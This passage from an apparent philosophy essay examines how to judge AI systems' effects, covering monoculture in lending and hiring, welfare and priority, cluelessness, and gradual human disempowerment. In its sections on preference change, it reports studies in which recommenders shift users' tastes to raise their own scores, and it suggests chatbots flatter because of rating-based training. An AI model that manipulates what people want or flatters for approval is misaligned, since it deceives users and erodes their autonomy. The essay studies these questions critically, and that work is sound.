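0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

so about one person in the region can't borrow anywhere. If all three banks use the same model, the number is 90. Each bank makes 90 mistakes in both cases, so an inspector who checked the banks separately would see no difference. Real lenders probably fall somewhere in between, because they use different methods but often read the same credit records.

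Computer scientists call this sort of uniformity algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an arbitrary decision, taken alone, usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but he doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue his own interests efficiently. (If he rejects people because of their race, he wrongs them, but not because his decision is arbitrary.) When one program applies the same arbitrary test across much of an industry, however, someone who fails it loses a large share of her opportunities. Creel and Hellman think a loss of this size requires a justification, which an arbitrary test can't provide.

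Creel and Hellman point out that over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, were using the same screening product, HireVue. Such a program can have equal error rates for men and women and still reject the same individuals every time, so the usual fairness tests may not detect the problem. They recommend making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, instead of trying to remove everything arbitrary.

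If one of the three banks replaced the shared model with another program that had learned from the same records and refused the same 90 people, none of those people would gain anything. Each bank could then truthfully say that its choice of program made no difference to who could borrow, although the three banks together had shut out 90 people. This is overdetermination again, and it is a good reason to judge a shared system as a whole, against a baseline in which lenders' decisions differ.

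If the bank went back to its loan officers and had enough money to lend, it would accept 60 of the 90. The officers would wrongly refuse 90 people whom the model accepts, but those people could borrow from the other banks. So the number of creditworthy people who can't borrow anywhere would fall from 90 to 30, even though this bank would make 120 mistakes instead of 90. Any of the three banks could do this. An inspector who studied them one at a time would find 60 people harmed at each and might report a total of 180, counting the same 60 people three times.

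Monoculture can also hurt the organizations that use the shared program. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the best candidate left on its list. Each firm can use its own manager's ranking or a more accurate program available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better using the program whatever the other does, yet when both use it, they hire worse candidates on average than if both had relied on their managers.

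An invented case shows how this can happen. One of three candidates is outstanding, and the other two are equally ordinary. A manager ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, and the program does so 70 per cent of the time. When either does not rank her first, she is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives the chance that a firm hires her.

| | Rival uses the program | Rival uses its manager |
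|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the program | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Firm uses its manager | 40.5% | 44% |

In both columns, the firm does better with the program, so both firms adopt it and each has a 42.5 per cent chance of hiring her. If both had kept their managers, each would have had a 44 per cent chance. The chance is lower with the program because two firms with the same list take its top two names, so they miss her whenever the program ranks her third. When the first manager misses her, the second manager assesses her independently.

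The effect disappears if the program is accurate enough. At 90 per cent accuracy, the firms would do better to share it than to rely on their managers. Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof also covers only two firms with one vacancy each. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms share a program, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in markets like the one it models. It leaves other models of monoculture for later research. But this result doesn't answer Creel and Hellman, because a market can fill its jobs well while rejecting the same few people everywhere.

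### The model, the product and the decision to use it

Several things that people often call "the system" affect a loan applicant. The model estimates her chance of repaying. The product built on it turns the estimate into a decision, with a cut-off and perhaps a right of appeal. The bank has also decided to deploy the product, using it for every application and letting the loan officers go. Each of these has its own alternatives. For example, the bank could keep the model but have officers reconsider everyone it refuses. They would accept 60 of the 90 applicants it wrongly refuses, leaving 30 wrong refusals.

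| What changes | Alternative | Wrong refusals under the alternative | The present system, with 90, is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A better model | 70 | 20 worse |
| The product | The same model, with officers reviewing refusals | 30 | 60 worse |
| The deployment | Officers alone | 120 | 30 better |

So the bank could have been right to deploy the model but wrong to leave out a review, though it would also have to take into account that the officers might approve some people who then default. The figures can't be added, because the better model and the officers' review might prevent some of the same refusals. For the same reason, we can't divide the 90 refusals into a share for the model, a share for the product and a share for the deployment. We can only ask what would happen if one of these changed and the others stayed the same.

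The self-driving car is similar. Its control program had two options and took the one that hurt Bob less, so it did well by that comparison. But the manufacturer had limited the program to those two options and set the driver's warning at ten seconds. If an immediate warning would have let Bob escape unhurt, the product was worse than it could have been. The decision to let people use such cars without watching the road needs a different comparison, perhaps with human drivers on the same roads, who might crash more often.

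These distinctions matter most for models that many companies build into their own products. Suppose a developer supplies the same language model to a hospital, where a pharmacist checks every answer, and to a health app, where nobody does. Both copies sometimes tell heart patients that they can stop taking their tablets. The hospital's pharmacist deletes this advice, but some of the app's users follow it and die. The tendency to give the advice belongs to the model, and the developer could reduce it everywhere by retraining. The deaths also depend on the app, and the company behind it could prevent many of them by hiring a pharmacist, even if the model never improved.

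## What makes the resulting world better or worse

A baseline lets people describe how the world with an AI system differs from the world without it. They also need a standard to judge whether the difference is an improvement. They might consider how people feel, whether people get what they want, whether lives contain things worth having, who gets the benefits, or whether anyone's rights are violated in the process.

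### What makes a life go well

A widower talks every evening to a chatbot that plays a devoted friend. He is happier than he was, and he believes that it is fond of him. If it feels nothing, is he better off?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of what is good for a person into three standard kinds, which have different implications for the widower. Hedonists think well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so they will say he is better off. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. A hedonist can reply that people who value real novels and real friends for their own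 sake generally enjoy life more, so hedonism itself explains why the machine puts us off.

According to desire theories, a person is better off if he gets what he wants. The widower wants a friend and doesn't have one, so in this respect he is no better off, even if he never finds out. Desire theories became popular with economists partly because choices are easier to observe than feelings. But satisfying some desires doesn't seem to benefit the person who has them. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning, and suffering if the desire goes unmet. An addict satisfies a strong desire every day, but hardly anyone would envy her. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to people's desires about their life as a whole, or count only the desires a person would keep if he were fully informed.

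Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, the widower is missing something important. Critics call such lists elitist, but believing that something is good for him doesn't justify taking his chatbot away.

These disagreements matter most for products that influence people's feelings and beliefs. They matter less when a bank's model refuses a driver a loan and he loses his van and then his work, because he feels worse, doesn't get what he wants and loses a worthwhile occupation.

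### Two designs and three groups

Even people who agree about what makes a life go well can disagree about how to compare one person's gains with another's losses. Suppose a public employment service wants to give jobseekers an assistant that finds vacancies and drafts applications. The jobseekers fall into three equal-sized groups, with average welfare of 40, 60 and 80. Design A works best for people who write easily, and the service would pay for it by closing its local offices. Design B uses plainer language and keeps the offices open.

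| | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 60 | 80 | 180 | 23.01 |
| Design A | 36 | 66 | 93 | 195 | 23.77 |
| Design B | 48 | 62 | 82 | 192 | 23.86 |

Utilitarians want the greatest sum of benefits, so they will choose A, which has a total of 195 compared with 192 for B. Someone who puts the worst off first will choose B, which leaves the worst off at 48 instead of 36.

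The square roots are a compromise. They give some weight to everybody, but a rise from 36 to 37 adds 0.083 to the sum, while a rise from 92 to 93 adds only 0.052. B wins narrowly. This is one version of the priority view, which McCarthy states in *The Priority View* as the idea that it matters more to benefit people the worse off they are. This is different from the fact that $100 helps a poor person more than a rich one, though the two are easy to confuse. Parfit points out in *Equality or Priority?* that the units have to stand for equal benefits, whoever receives them. The welfare figures already reflect that money is more useful to the poor, and the square root adds a moral weight on top.

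How much extra weight to give the worse off is a further choice. Parfit discusses a case of Thomas Nagel's, in which a father has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. If the family moves to the city, the healthy child's welfare is 20 and the other's is 10. In the suburbs, it is 25 and 9. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even though the benefit is smaller, but he adds that this urgency may not be decisive. If we add the square roots of the children's welfare, the suburbs are better, by 8 to 7.63, though a steep enough weighting toward the worse off would favor the city.

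Egalitarians also prefer B, but for a different reason. They think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, and B narrows the gap between the top and bottom groups from 40 points to 34, while A widens it to 57. But a service could also remove the gap by lowering everyone to 36, which would be better for nobody. This "levelling down" troubles many people who had considered themselves egalitarians. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak proposes that inequality is not bad in itself, but that the good of those who are worse off counts for more because of their relative position. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the bottom group up, for example, B scores 350 and A scores 333.

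The total rises under A, but the worst-off group has a complaint, because its members would be 4 points worse off than they are now and 12 points worse off than under B. The other groups could complain about B, since A would give them 4 and 11 points more, but neither difference is as large as 12, and B still leaves both groups better off than they are now. The utilitarian adds the 4 and the 11 and judges that the other groups' 15 points outweigh the worst-off group's 12.

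She could answer that the winners should share. If the service could move 11 points from the top group and 1 from the middle group to the bottom one, A would give 48, 65 and 82, which is at least as good as B for everyone. But this supports A only when it is combined with the transfer.

There is also reason to doubt the narrow margins. Parfit believes that precise differences in how well off people are do not exist even in principle. If B gave the bottom group 46 instead of 48, A would score higher on square roots. It would be more sensible to treat that comparison as a tie and focus on the 12 points, which a small error would not erase.

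None of the columns records rights. If design B achieved its results by reading jobseekers' private messages without permission, the numbers could be exactly the same, and many people would reject it before they looked at them. Nozick objected more generally to judging a distribution by its pattern, because people often have prior claims to the goods in it. Someone who agrees with him will want to know whether the jobseekers were entitled to the offices that A would close. (Whether the service had the authority to decide is a separate matter, which no ranking of outcomes settles.)

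### Systems that change what people want

An employment service that ranked designs for its AI assistant by how well they satisfied users would have a problem, because an assistant that talks to people every day can change what they want, and so change the preferences by which they judge it. Makers of simpler products, such as kettles, seldom have this problem.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates how recommenders can change users' tastes. Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items that pointed the same way. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximized only engagement with the next item. Another used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error,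 to maximize engagement over the long run. The second recommender moved users away from their original tastes and concentrated them in one part of the circle. The first did the same to a lesser degree.

The researchers then scored the recommendations against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if they had seen random items, which stood in for having no recommender.

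| Recommender | Scored by current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender is the best of the three when judged by users' current tastes, but the worst when judged by their initial tastes or their tastes under random items. The last row shows a version that Carroll and colleagues also trained to suit those other two sets of tastes, which reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. This version was bound to do fairly well on measures it had trained on, and the researchers deliberately set up the simulation so that shifting people's tastes would benefit the recommender. The experiment therefore shows that a recommender can look excellent by a standard it has altered, but not how often this happens with real users.

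When a system changes what a person wants, whether the result is better or worse can depend on which of that person's preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and 100 by his new ones.

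| Who judges | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Bob lives through each day, so perhaps his view on that day should count. But if it does, a system with at least three days will always do best by converting him. People often understand their lives better in hindsight, which favours Bob's view at the end. But a system judged only by that final view has even more reason to manipulate him, since it can shape the views by which he will judge it. Carroll and colleagues think this second case resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it, and that this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

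Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, an assistant following the same rule would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to recover. The rule can also hold people to ambitions they have outgrown. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his earlier preferences would talk him into becoming a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

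Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either allows influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to its doing nothing. In Bob's case, this leaves doing nothing as the only option. A piano teacher might also break this rule if her pupil hated the early lessons and would have kept hating them had she stopped.

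We can't tell from the numbers whether Bob was wronged. If the system had led him to morning runs instead of conspiracy theories, and he had dreaded them at first and then loved them, every entry in the table could be the same. Most people would think this system had done him good, but they would be relying on something outside the table, such as how the system changed his mind or whether what he came to want was worth wanting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about AI design in general, arguing that if the only goal is to satisfy people's stated preferences, we can't distinguish systems that respect people from systems that shape what people come to want.

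Watching what people choose doesn't solve this. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot about the same topic may care about it, or her next question may partly reflect the chatbot's earlier replies, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests. One could instead ask people directly whether they want a system to influence them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a survey in which 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to persuade users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. These preferences are useful evidence, but a system could eventually change them too.

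### Sour grapes

Philosophers worried about changed preferences before recommender systems existed. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), the philosopher Jon Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of justice if people adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason to keep them from him. Yet a utilitarian who looked only at his preferences would find that he lost nothing without the grapes.

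Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made a related criticism. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, Elster focuses on how the fox rationalizes after the fact, while Sen and Nussbaum are more concerned with self-denial, in which deprived people learn to ask for very little. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's idea is about how a preference arose and doesn't depend on any objective account of well-being. As a remedy, Sen and Nussbaum also ask what people have reason to value.

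If the employment service's assistant never shows a young woman any training courses, she may stop wanting to be an electrician and report that she is satisfied. Elster would ask whether she gave up the ambition because it seemed out of reach. Sen and Nussbaum would ask whether she had reason to value that career and whether she had a real chance at it.

Bob's case is worse than the fox's in one way. Nobody gained from the fox's change of heart, whereas the recommender gets a higher score because Bob has changed.

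Not every adapted preference is suspect, though. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love choreography has adapted, and it would be insulting to discount her happiness. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the rest. This test works well for the dancer, but Bob, once converted, may appraise his new beliefs highly. When a system can alter the appraisal along with the preference, it makes sense to ask Sen and Nussbaum's question too. Somebody then has to decide what Bob has reason to value, and it would be unwise to let the company that runs the recommender decide.

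### Tasioulas and Russell

The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas thinks preferences are the wrong foundation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he argues that leading figures in AI treat preference utilitarianism as close to the default. His main example is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He reads Russell as claiming, in *Human Compatible* (2019), that the right thing to do is whatever most fulfils human preferences overall.

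Tasioulas believes the objections to judging outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences are fatal. If enough Romans want to watch lions kill a few Christians, their preferences could outweigh those of the victims. Many preferences are racist or sexist, rest on false information, or are adaptations to oppression. Ethics, he says, is partly about what we ought to prefer, so it can't treat existing preferences as final.

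Tasioulas would replace the single goal with several values that can't always be put on one scale. Teaching might be a better career for someone than surgery even if no single career is best for her. Bail decisions involve the chance that a defendant will abscond, but also the seriousness of the charge and the effect of detention on his children. Procedures also matter in themselves. If a machine diagnoses cancer more accurately than a doctor, most patients will be glad to use it, but a prisoner sentenced by a machine has lost something even if the sentence is fairer, because no fellow citizen judged him. Tasioulas also thinks that a good life consists largely in doing worthwhile things rather than passively receiving benefits, so a government that put a happiness drug in the water would not give people good lives. For the same reason, he doubts that a basic income would make up for the mass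 loss of work unless people found something as fulfilling to do.

A consequentialist can accept much of this, because most of it is an objection to relying on preferences, not to judging by results. She could adopt an objective list of goods that included friendship, achievement and taking part in public life, and count being sentenced by a machine as a bad feature of the outcome. In the lions example, she could refuse to count pleasure in other people's deaths. But then preferences no longer settle what is good, which concedes that part of the argument to Tasioulas. He would also say that the Christians have a right to their lives that doesn't depend on adding up benefits and harms. She will want to explain that right by the interests it protects, and they will probably continue to disagree about this.

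If values don't share a scale, comparing 195 with 192 may not mean much. She can avoid this problem by ruling out only options that are worse than another in every respect. Design B is better than the present for all three groups, so the service shouldn't leave things as they are, but the choice between A and B is still open to debate.

Responding to similar critics in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that nobody he knows in the field thinks there is one universal set of values to put into machines. He wants machines that stay uncertain about what people want and so keep asking. This answers the charge of imposing one code on everybody, but not Tasioulas's question of whether preferences would be the right standard even if the machine knew them perfectly. Russell is not complacent about preferences either, since he co-wrote both studies of how systems can change them.

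*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats preferences as evidence of people's values and reasons rather than as the goal. This seems right, and it explains the problem with relying on Bob's new tastes. The recommender instilled them to raise its own score, so they are poor evidence of what he values.

### Whose welfare counts

The employment service counted only its users. Suppose there is a fourth group of the same size, who look for work without the assistant and whose welfare is now 60. Design A doesn't affect them. Design B helps its poorest users partly by getting them jobs that people in the fourth group would otherwise have had, which lowers the fourth group's welfare to 50. A company that surveyed only its own customers would miss this loss. With the fourth group included, A has the higher total welfare, 255 to 242, and the higher sum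 of square roots, 31.51 to 30.93. B is still better if the worst off take priority, or if the designs are judged by the gap between the top and bottom groups.

It is hard to find a principled reason to exclude the outsiders. Parfit observes that if inequality is bad in itself, it should not matter where or when people live, so it would be bad that Stone Age hunters were worse off than we are. Those who find this absurd may instead object to injustice within a community, or to the effects of inequality, such as envy and servility. Even they would have to include the outsiders here, because the outsiders live in the same country and compete for the same jobs.

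Later generations are harder to include. Nobody can survey them, and their preferences will partly depend on the systems they grow up with, so a design that suits present preferences may suit them badly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems tied closely to people's past preferences become misaligned as society changes. The table of designs, like Parfit's examples, also compares outcomes with the same people in them. But over a century, a technology that affects where people work and whom they meet will also affect who is born, so nobody can simply compare how each person fares under two designs.

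Animals can't state their preferences, so if farm software raises egg production by crowding hens, a standard based on stated preferences will miss their suffering. A hedonist will count it directly. An objective list that features knowledge and achievement fits hens poorly, and some philosophers think different kinds of creature need different accounts of well-being. Tasioulas criticizes the habit of valuing animals only for their part in human life, and includes their well-being among the things AI should advance.

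He thinks it is too speculative to allow for the dignity of machines yet, though he accepts that a general AI would make the question pressing, because human dignity depends so much on our capacity to reason. If AI systems turn out to be sentient, a hedonist has to count their welfare. A desire theorist may have to count it even if they aren't sentient, depending on whether wanting something requires feeling.

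Counting the welfare of AI systems would cause serious problems for any standard that adds up welfare. If a company could run a billion copies of a contented program, each with a welfare of 1, their total would exceed that of ten million people at 80. The company could also make the program want something easy to supply, and unlike Bob, the program would have no earlier self who could object. As long as nobody knows whether such systems feel anything, their possible welfare would be better listed separately, so that a large and doubtful number doesn't hide a design's effects on people, whether or not they use it.

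## Judging effects that are unknown or far off

People who agree about what would make the world better may still not know whether a particular AI system will do so. They can judge it by its actual consequences, by the consequences they should expect given the odds, or only by the consequences that someone could have foreseen, and their judgment will often depend on which standard they use.

Suppose a company can release a system that has a 99.9 per cent chance of a gain of 1 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a loss of 2,000. The expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

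0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1.001

The release is a bad bet, but 999 times in 1,000 it will look like a good decision afterwards.

Even a long run of successes would be weak evidence that the company had been careful. If it made 100 such releases with independent risks, there would be a 90 per cent chance that all of them went well. If each risk were ten times smaller, each release would be a good bet instead of a bad one, with an expected value of about 0.8, but the chance of a clean record would rise only to 99 per cent.

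In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves defines both standards. Considering only consequences, one act is objectively better than another if its consequences are better, and subjectively better if its consequences have higher expected value given what the agent believes when she decides. "Foreseeable" also has two senses. The narrow sense covers only effects that someone can predict with reasonable confidence, which would exclude the company's disaster because it probably won't happen. The wider sense, which Greaves uses for subjective judgements, covers any effect, however improbable, that people have reason to think more likely if they act one way than another. A company that calls a disaster unforeseeable may be relying on the narrow sense when the wider one is fairer.

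Whether the system was good for people depends on its actual results. The managers had to decide before they knew those results, so it makes more sense to judge their decision by how likely good and bad outcomes were, given the evidence they had or should have gathered. A system can also be dangerous without having hurt anyone, like a lorry with worn brakes that never has to stop suddenly. If the release turns out well by luck, a critic can consistently say that the system did some good, that it was dangerous, and that the managers were wrong to release it.

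### Moral luck

Many people find it hard to ignore the result when they judge the managers. Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. He will blame himself for a child's death if she runs into the road and his brakes fail, but only slightly for the neglect if no child appears. He is equally careless in both cases and has no control over whether a child runs into the road.

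The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines moral luck as a case in which we can correctly judge someone morally even though a significant part of what we judge her for was beyond her control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase, expected it to sound like a contradiction. His example, as the entry describes it, is a partly fictional Gauguin who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will be any good. Williams thinks we will judge him differently if he becomes a great painter. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, considers the opposite view, that luck can never vindicate a bad gamble. He says this view seems wrong but doesn't claim to have a satisfactory solution.

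Suppose two companies take the same bad risk with the same precautions, and only one causes a disaster. People have some reasons to treat them differently that don't depend on moral luck. The unlucky company has victims to compensate, and the disaster gives investigators a reason to look at its records. If Nagel is right, its managers may also deserve more blame. But a regulator who acted only after disasters would punish about one such risk in a thousand, and the other companies would learn that taking such risks is profitable.

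Moral luck doesn't make the systems harder to judge. It is puzzling because it seems unfair to blame people for what they can't control, but evaluating a system morally doesn't involve blaming it.

### The cluelessness objection

The managers in the example at least knew the odds. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that consequentialism can't guide us because we have no idea what most of the consequences of our acts will be. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he reasoned that many acts affect which people will exist, and those people's lives have enormous consequences that nobody can trace. The effects anyone can foresee are "a drop in the ocean" by comparison.

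Greaves illustrates this with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both then continue home slightly later or earlier than they otherwise would have, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything that child and her descendants do then results partly from that help.

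The number of people affected by such effects probably grows with time, and the good and bad effects won't reliably cancel out. If each of 10,000 later effects is equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total will be about 80 away from zero on average, and this average distance grows as more effects accumulate. The total could easily outweigh the benefit to the old lady.

Greaves accepts that we can hardly ever know which of two acts will turn out better, but she denies that this matters for expected value. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might leaving her at the kerb, by an equally plausible route. If we give the two stories equal probability, they cancel out when we compare the expected value of the two acts.

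Lenman rejects this reply because it relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book on a shelf is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if each colour is a separate option. Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors who interpret medical trials also start from roughly even probabilities, and few people want to give up that practice.

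Consequentialism might survive even if Lenman were right about how little we know. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real world. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, disputes Lenman's premises, but adds that what matters is in any case a separate question from whether we can track it. Dorsey's comparison and this distinction defend consequentialism as an account of what matters, but they don't help anyone decide what to do.

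### Simple and complex cases

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a more serious problem in what she calls complex cases, where we have some reason to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than its rival's, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The usual calculation counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Unlike the stories about the dictator, the arguments on the two sides are not mirror images, so we can't assume that they balance.

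Greaves suggests that in such cases a reasonable person may have a range of probabilities instead of one. If some probabilities in the range favour one act and others favour the other, a liberal rule permits both acts and a restrictive rule permits neither. On a third rule, it is indeterminate which act is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why these choices feel so uncomfortable. But she also points out that choosing a job has much the same structure, and most people are able to do that. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

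### Whether there is anything to know

Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that the problem isn't only ignorance, because there is often no truth about what would have followed from an act nobody performed. Suppose you help an old lady when you could have gone to the pub. Since you didn't go, going to the pub has no consequences, so a consequentialist has to ask what would have happened if you had gone. But if someone would then have tossed a coin, it is neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. Hájek thinks the same applies to which children people would have conceived, and so to most of later history.

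The problem would remain in a world without chance, because "going to the pub" doesn't specify the millisecond at which you arrive, and a different millisecond could change which children are born. Even if God told you the best millisecond, you couldn't time your arrival that precisely, a limitation Hájek calls clumsiness.

Hájek's argument affects every comparison between an AI system and a baseline. The claim that the bank's loan officers would have accepted 60 people whom the model refused is fairly safe, because it is short-term and not very specific. (Hájek doubts even such claims, but admits that common sense is against him.) But if he is right, there is no single history that the country would have had by 2080 without chatbots.

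He recommends considering the chances of different outcomes instead of "what would happen." He imagines a psychopath who connects a doomsday device to a coin toss, so that heads destroys the world. The coin might land tails, so it isn't true that billions of people would die. The act is wrong because it creates a one in two chance that they will. Chances are also easier to know than outcomes. When balls fall through a board full of pegs, nobody can predict where a particular ball will land, but releasing them all further to the left moves the pile at the bottom to the left. Likewise, a baseline can be a range of possible futures, and people can ask whether a system makes the better or worse ones more likely.

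### Whether general-purpose AI is a complex case

A chatbot's advice about a recipe might delay someone's dinner and so affect who is born, but it is as likely to prevent a dictator's birth as to cause one. Greaves's reply to Lenman covers this case. Releasing a general-purpose system to millions of people is different because there are specific reasons for and against it, with no agreed weights. It might speed up medical research and help tenants who can't afford lawyers, but it might also take away people's work and give a few companies great influence over politics. Greaves counts large policy decisions, such as whether to go to war, among the complex cases, and releasing general-purpose AI seems to belong with them, partly because nobody can list its uses in advance.

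Lenman holds that agents who care about consequences should care about the visible ones. A developer who interpreted this narrowly would test for dangerous medical advice and ignore slow changes in work and politics. Ignoring effects is reasonable when nobody has any particular reason to expect them, but not when people can already describe their likely causes. On Greaves's view, the developer may find that different reasonable probability assignments support different decisions about releasing the system, and perhaps that there is no determinate answer. Hájek accepts that some choices are like this, but his approach suggests that two ways of releasing the same system can be easier to compare than releasing it and withholding it. For example, skipping a cheap safety test makes bad outcomes more likely whatever else happens this century.

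Some effects are also easier to foresee in aggregate than for any one person. Suppose a chatbot makes each user 0.1 percentage points less likely to go to a public meeting this year. No user would notice, and nobody could tell which users had stayed at home because of it. But with 50 million users, about 50,000 fewer people would attend. If this went on for years, some meetings might stop being held, and people who had never used the chatbot would have no meeting to go to. An experiment lasting a few weeks could miss all of this.

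### Losing influence without a harmful act

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a slow process of this kind could end in catastrophe. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
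3. If AI systems replace that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution can spread to the others.
6. So people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, so businesses mostly need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need people as taxpayers and as soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, so they can do only so much damage before they die out. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with states funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens.

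Repairing one institution can put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost their job, those people can still buy food. But they then depend more on the government, which has less need of them.

People could lose influence without anyone intending it. A company might let AI systems make its investment decisions because its rivals have done so, and each system might do exactly what the company asked. Kulveit and colleagues think people might even grow richer for a time while losing influence, which they call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems could outbid them for land and energy.

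Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this argument treats technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders, with each change reinforcing the next and nothing pushing back. He points out that people form movements, and that their fear of a technology can change its course before it arrives. Borrowing an image from a history of warfare, he says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He expects serious conflict over AI, and futures that branch or reverse.

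Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that people might not coordinate in time, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. But they believe people can still prevent this outcome.

The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance is likely to succeed if it comes early. Australia planned an AI regulator after a break-in with a date and an identifiable victim, but a slow loss of influence may never include a single event that prompts people to act. Jedlička's best answer is that people can react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened.

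The second step also needs more support. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government relies less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government needed almost nothing from them.

If the argument is even partly right, judging each system separately will miss the problem. Every company could show that its own switch to AI barely changed how much influence people have, as each bank could when all the lenders shared one model.

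### What people can judge in advance

When nobody can predict the outcome of a decision, people can still ask whether they could undo it if it went wrong. Suppose a city council is considering an AI system to handle benefit claims for five years. Compared with the present arrangement, the system is worth 10 a year more if it works and 30 a year less if it fails. The council could dismiss its caseworkers and be stuck with the system for all five years, or it could pay 1 a year to keep enough of them to return to the old arrangement after one bad year. The table gives the expected value of each plan compared with making no change.

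| Chance that the system fails | Dismiss the caseworkers | Keep some caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 41.2 |
| 20% | 10 | 29.8 |
| 40% | −30 | 14.6 |

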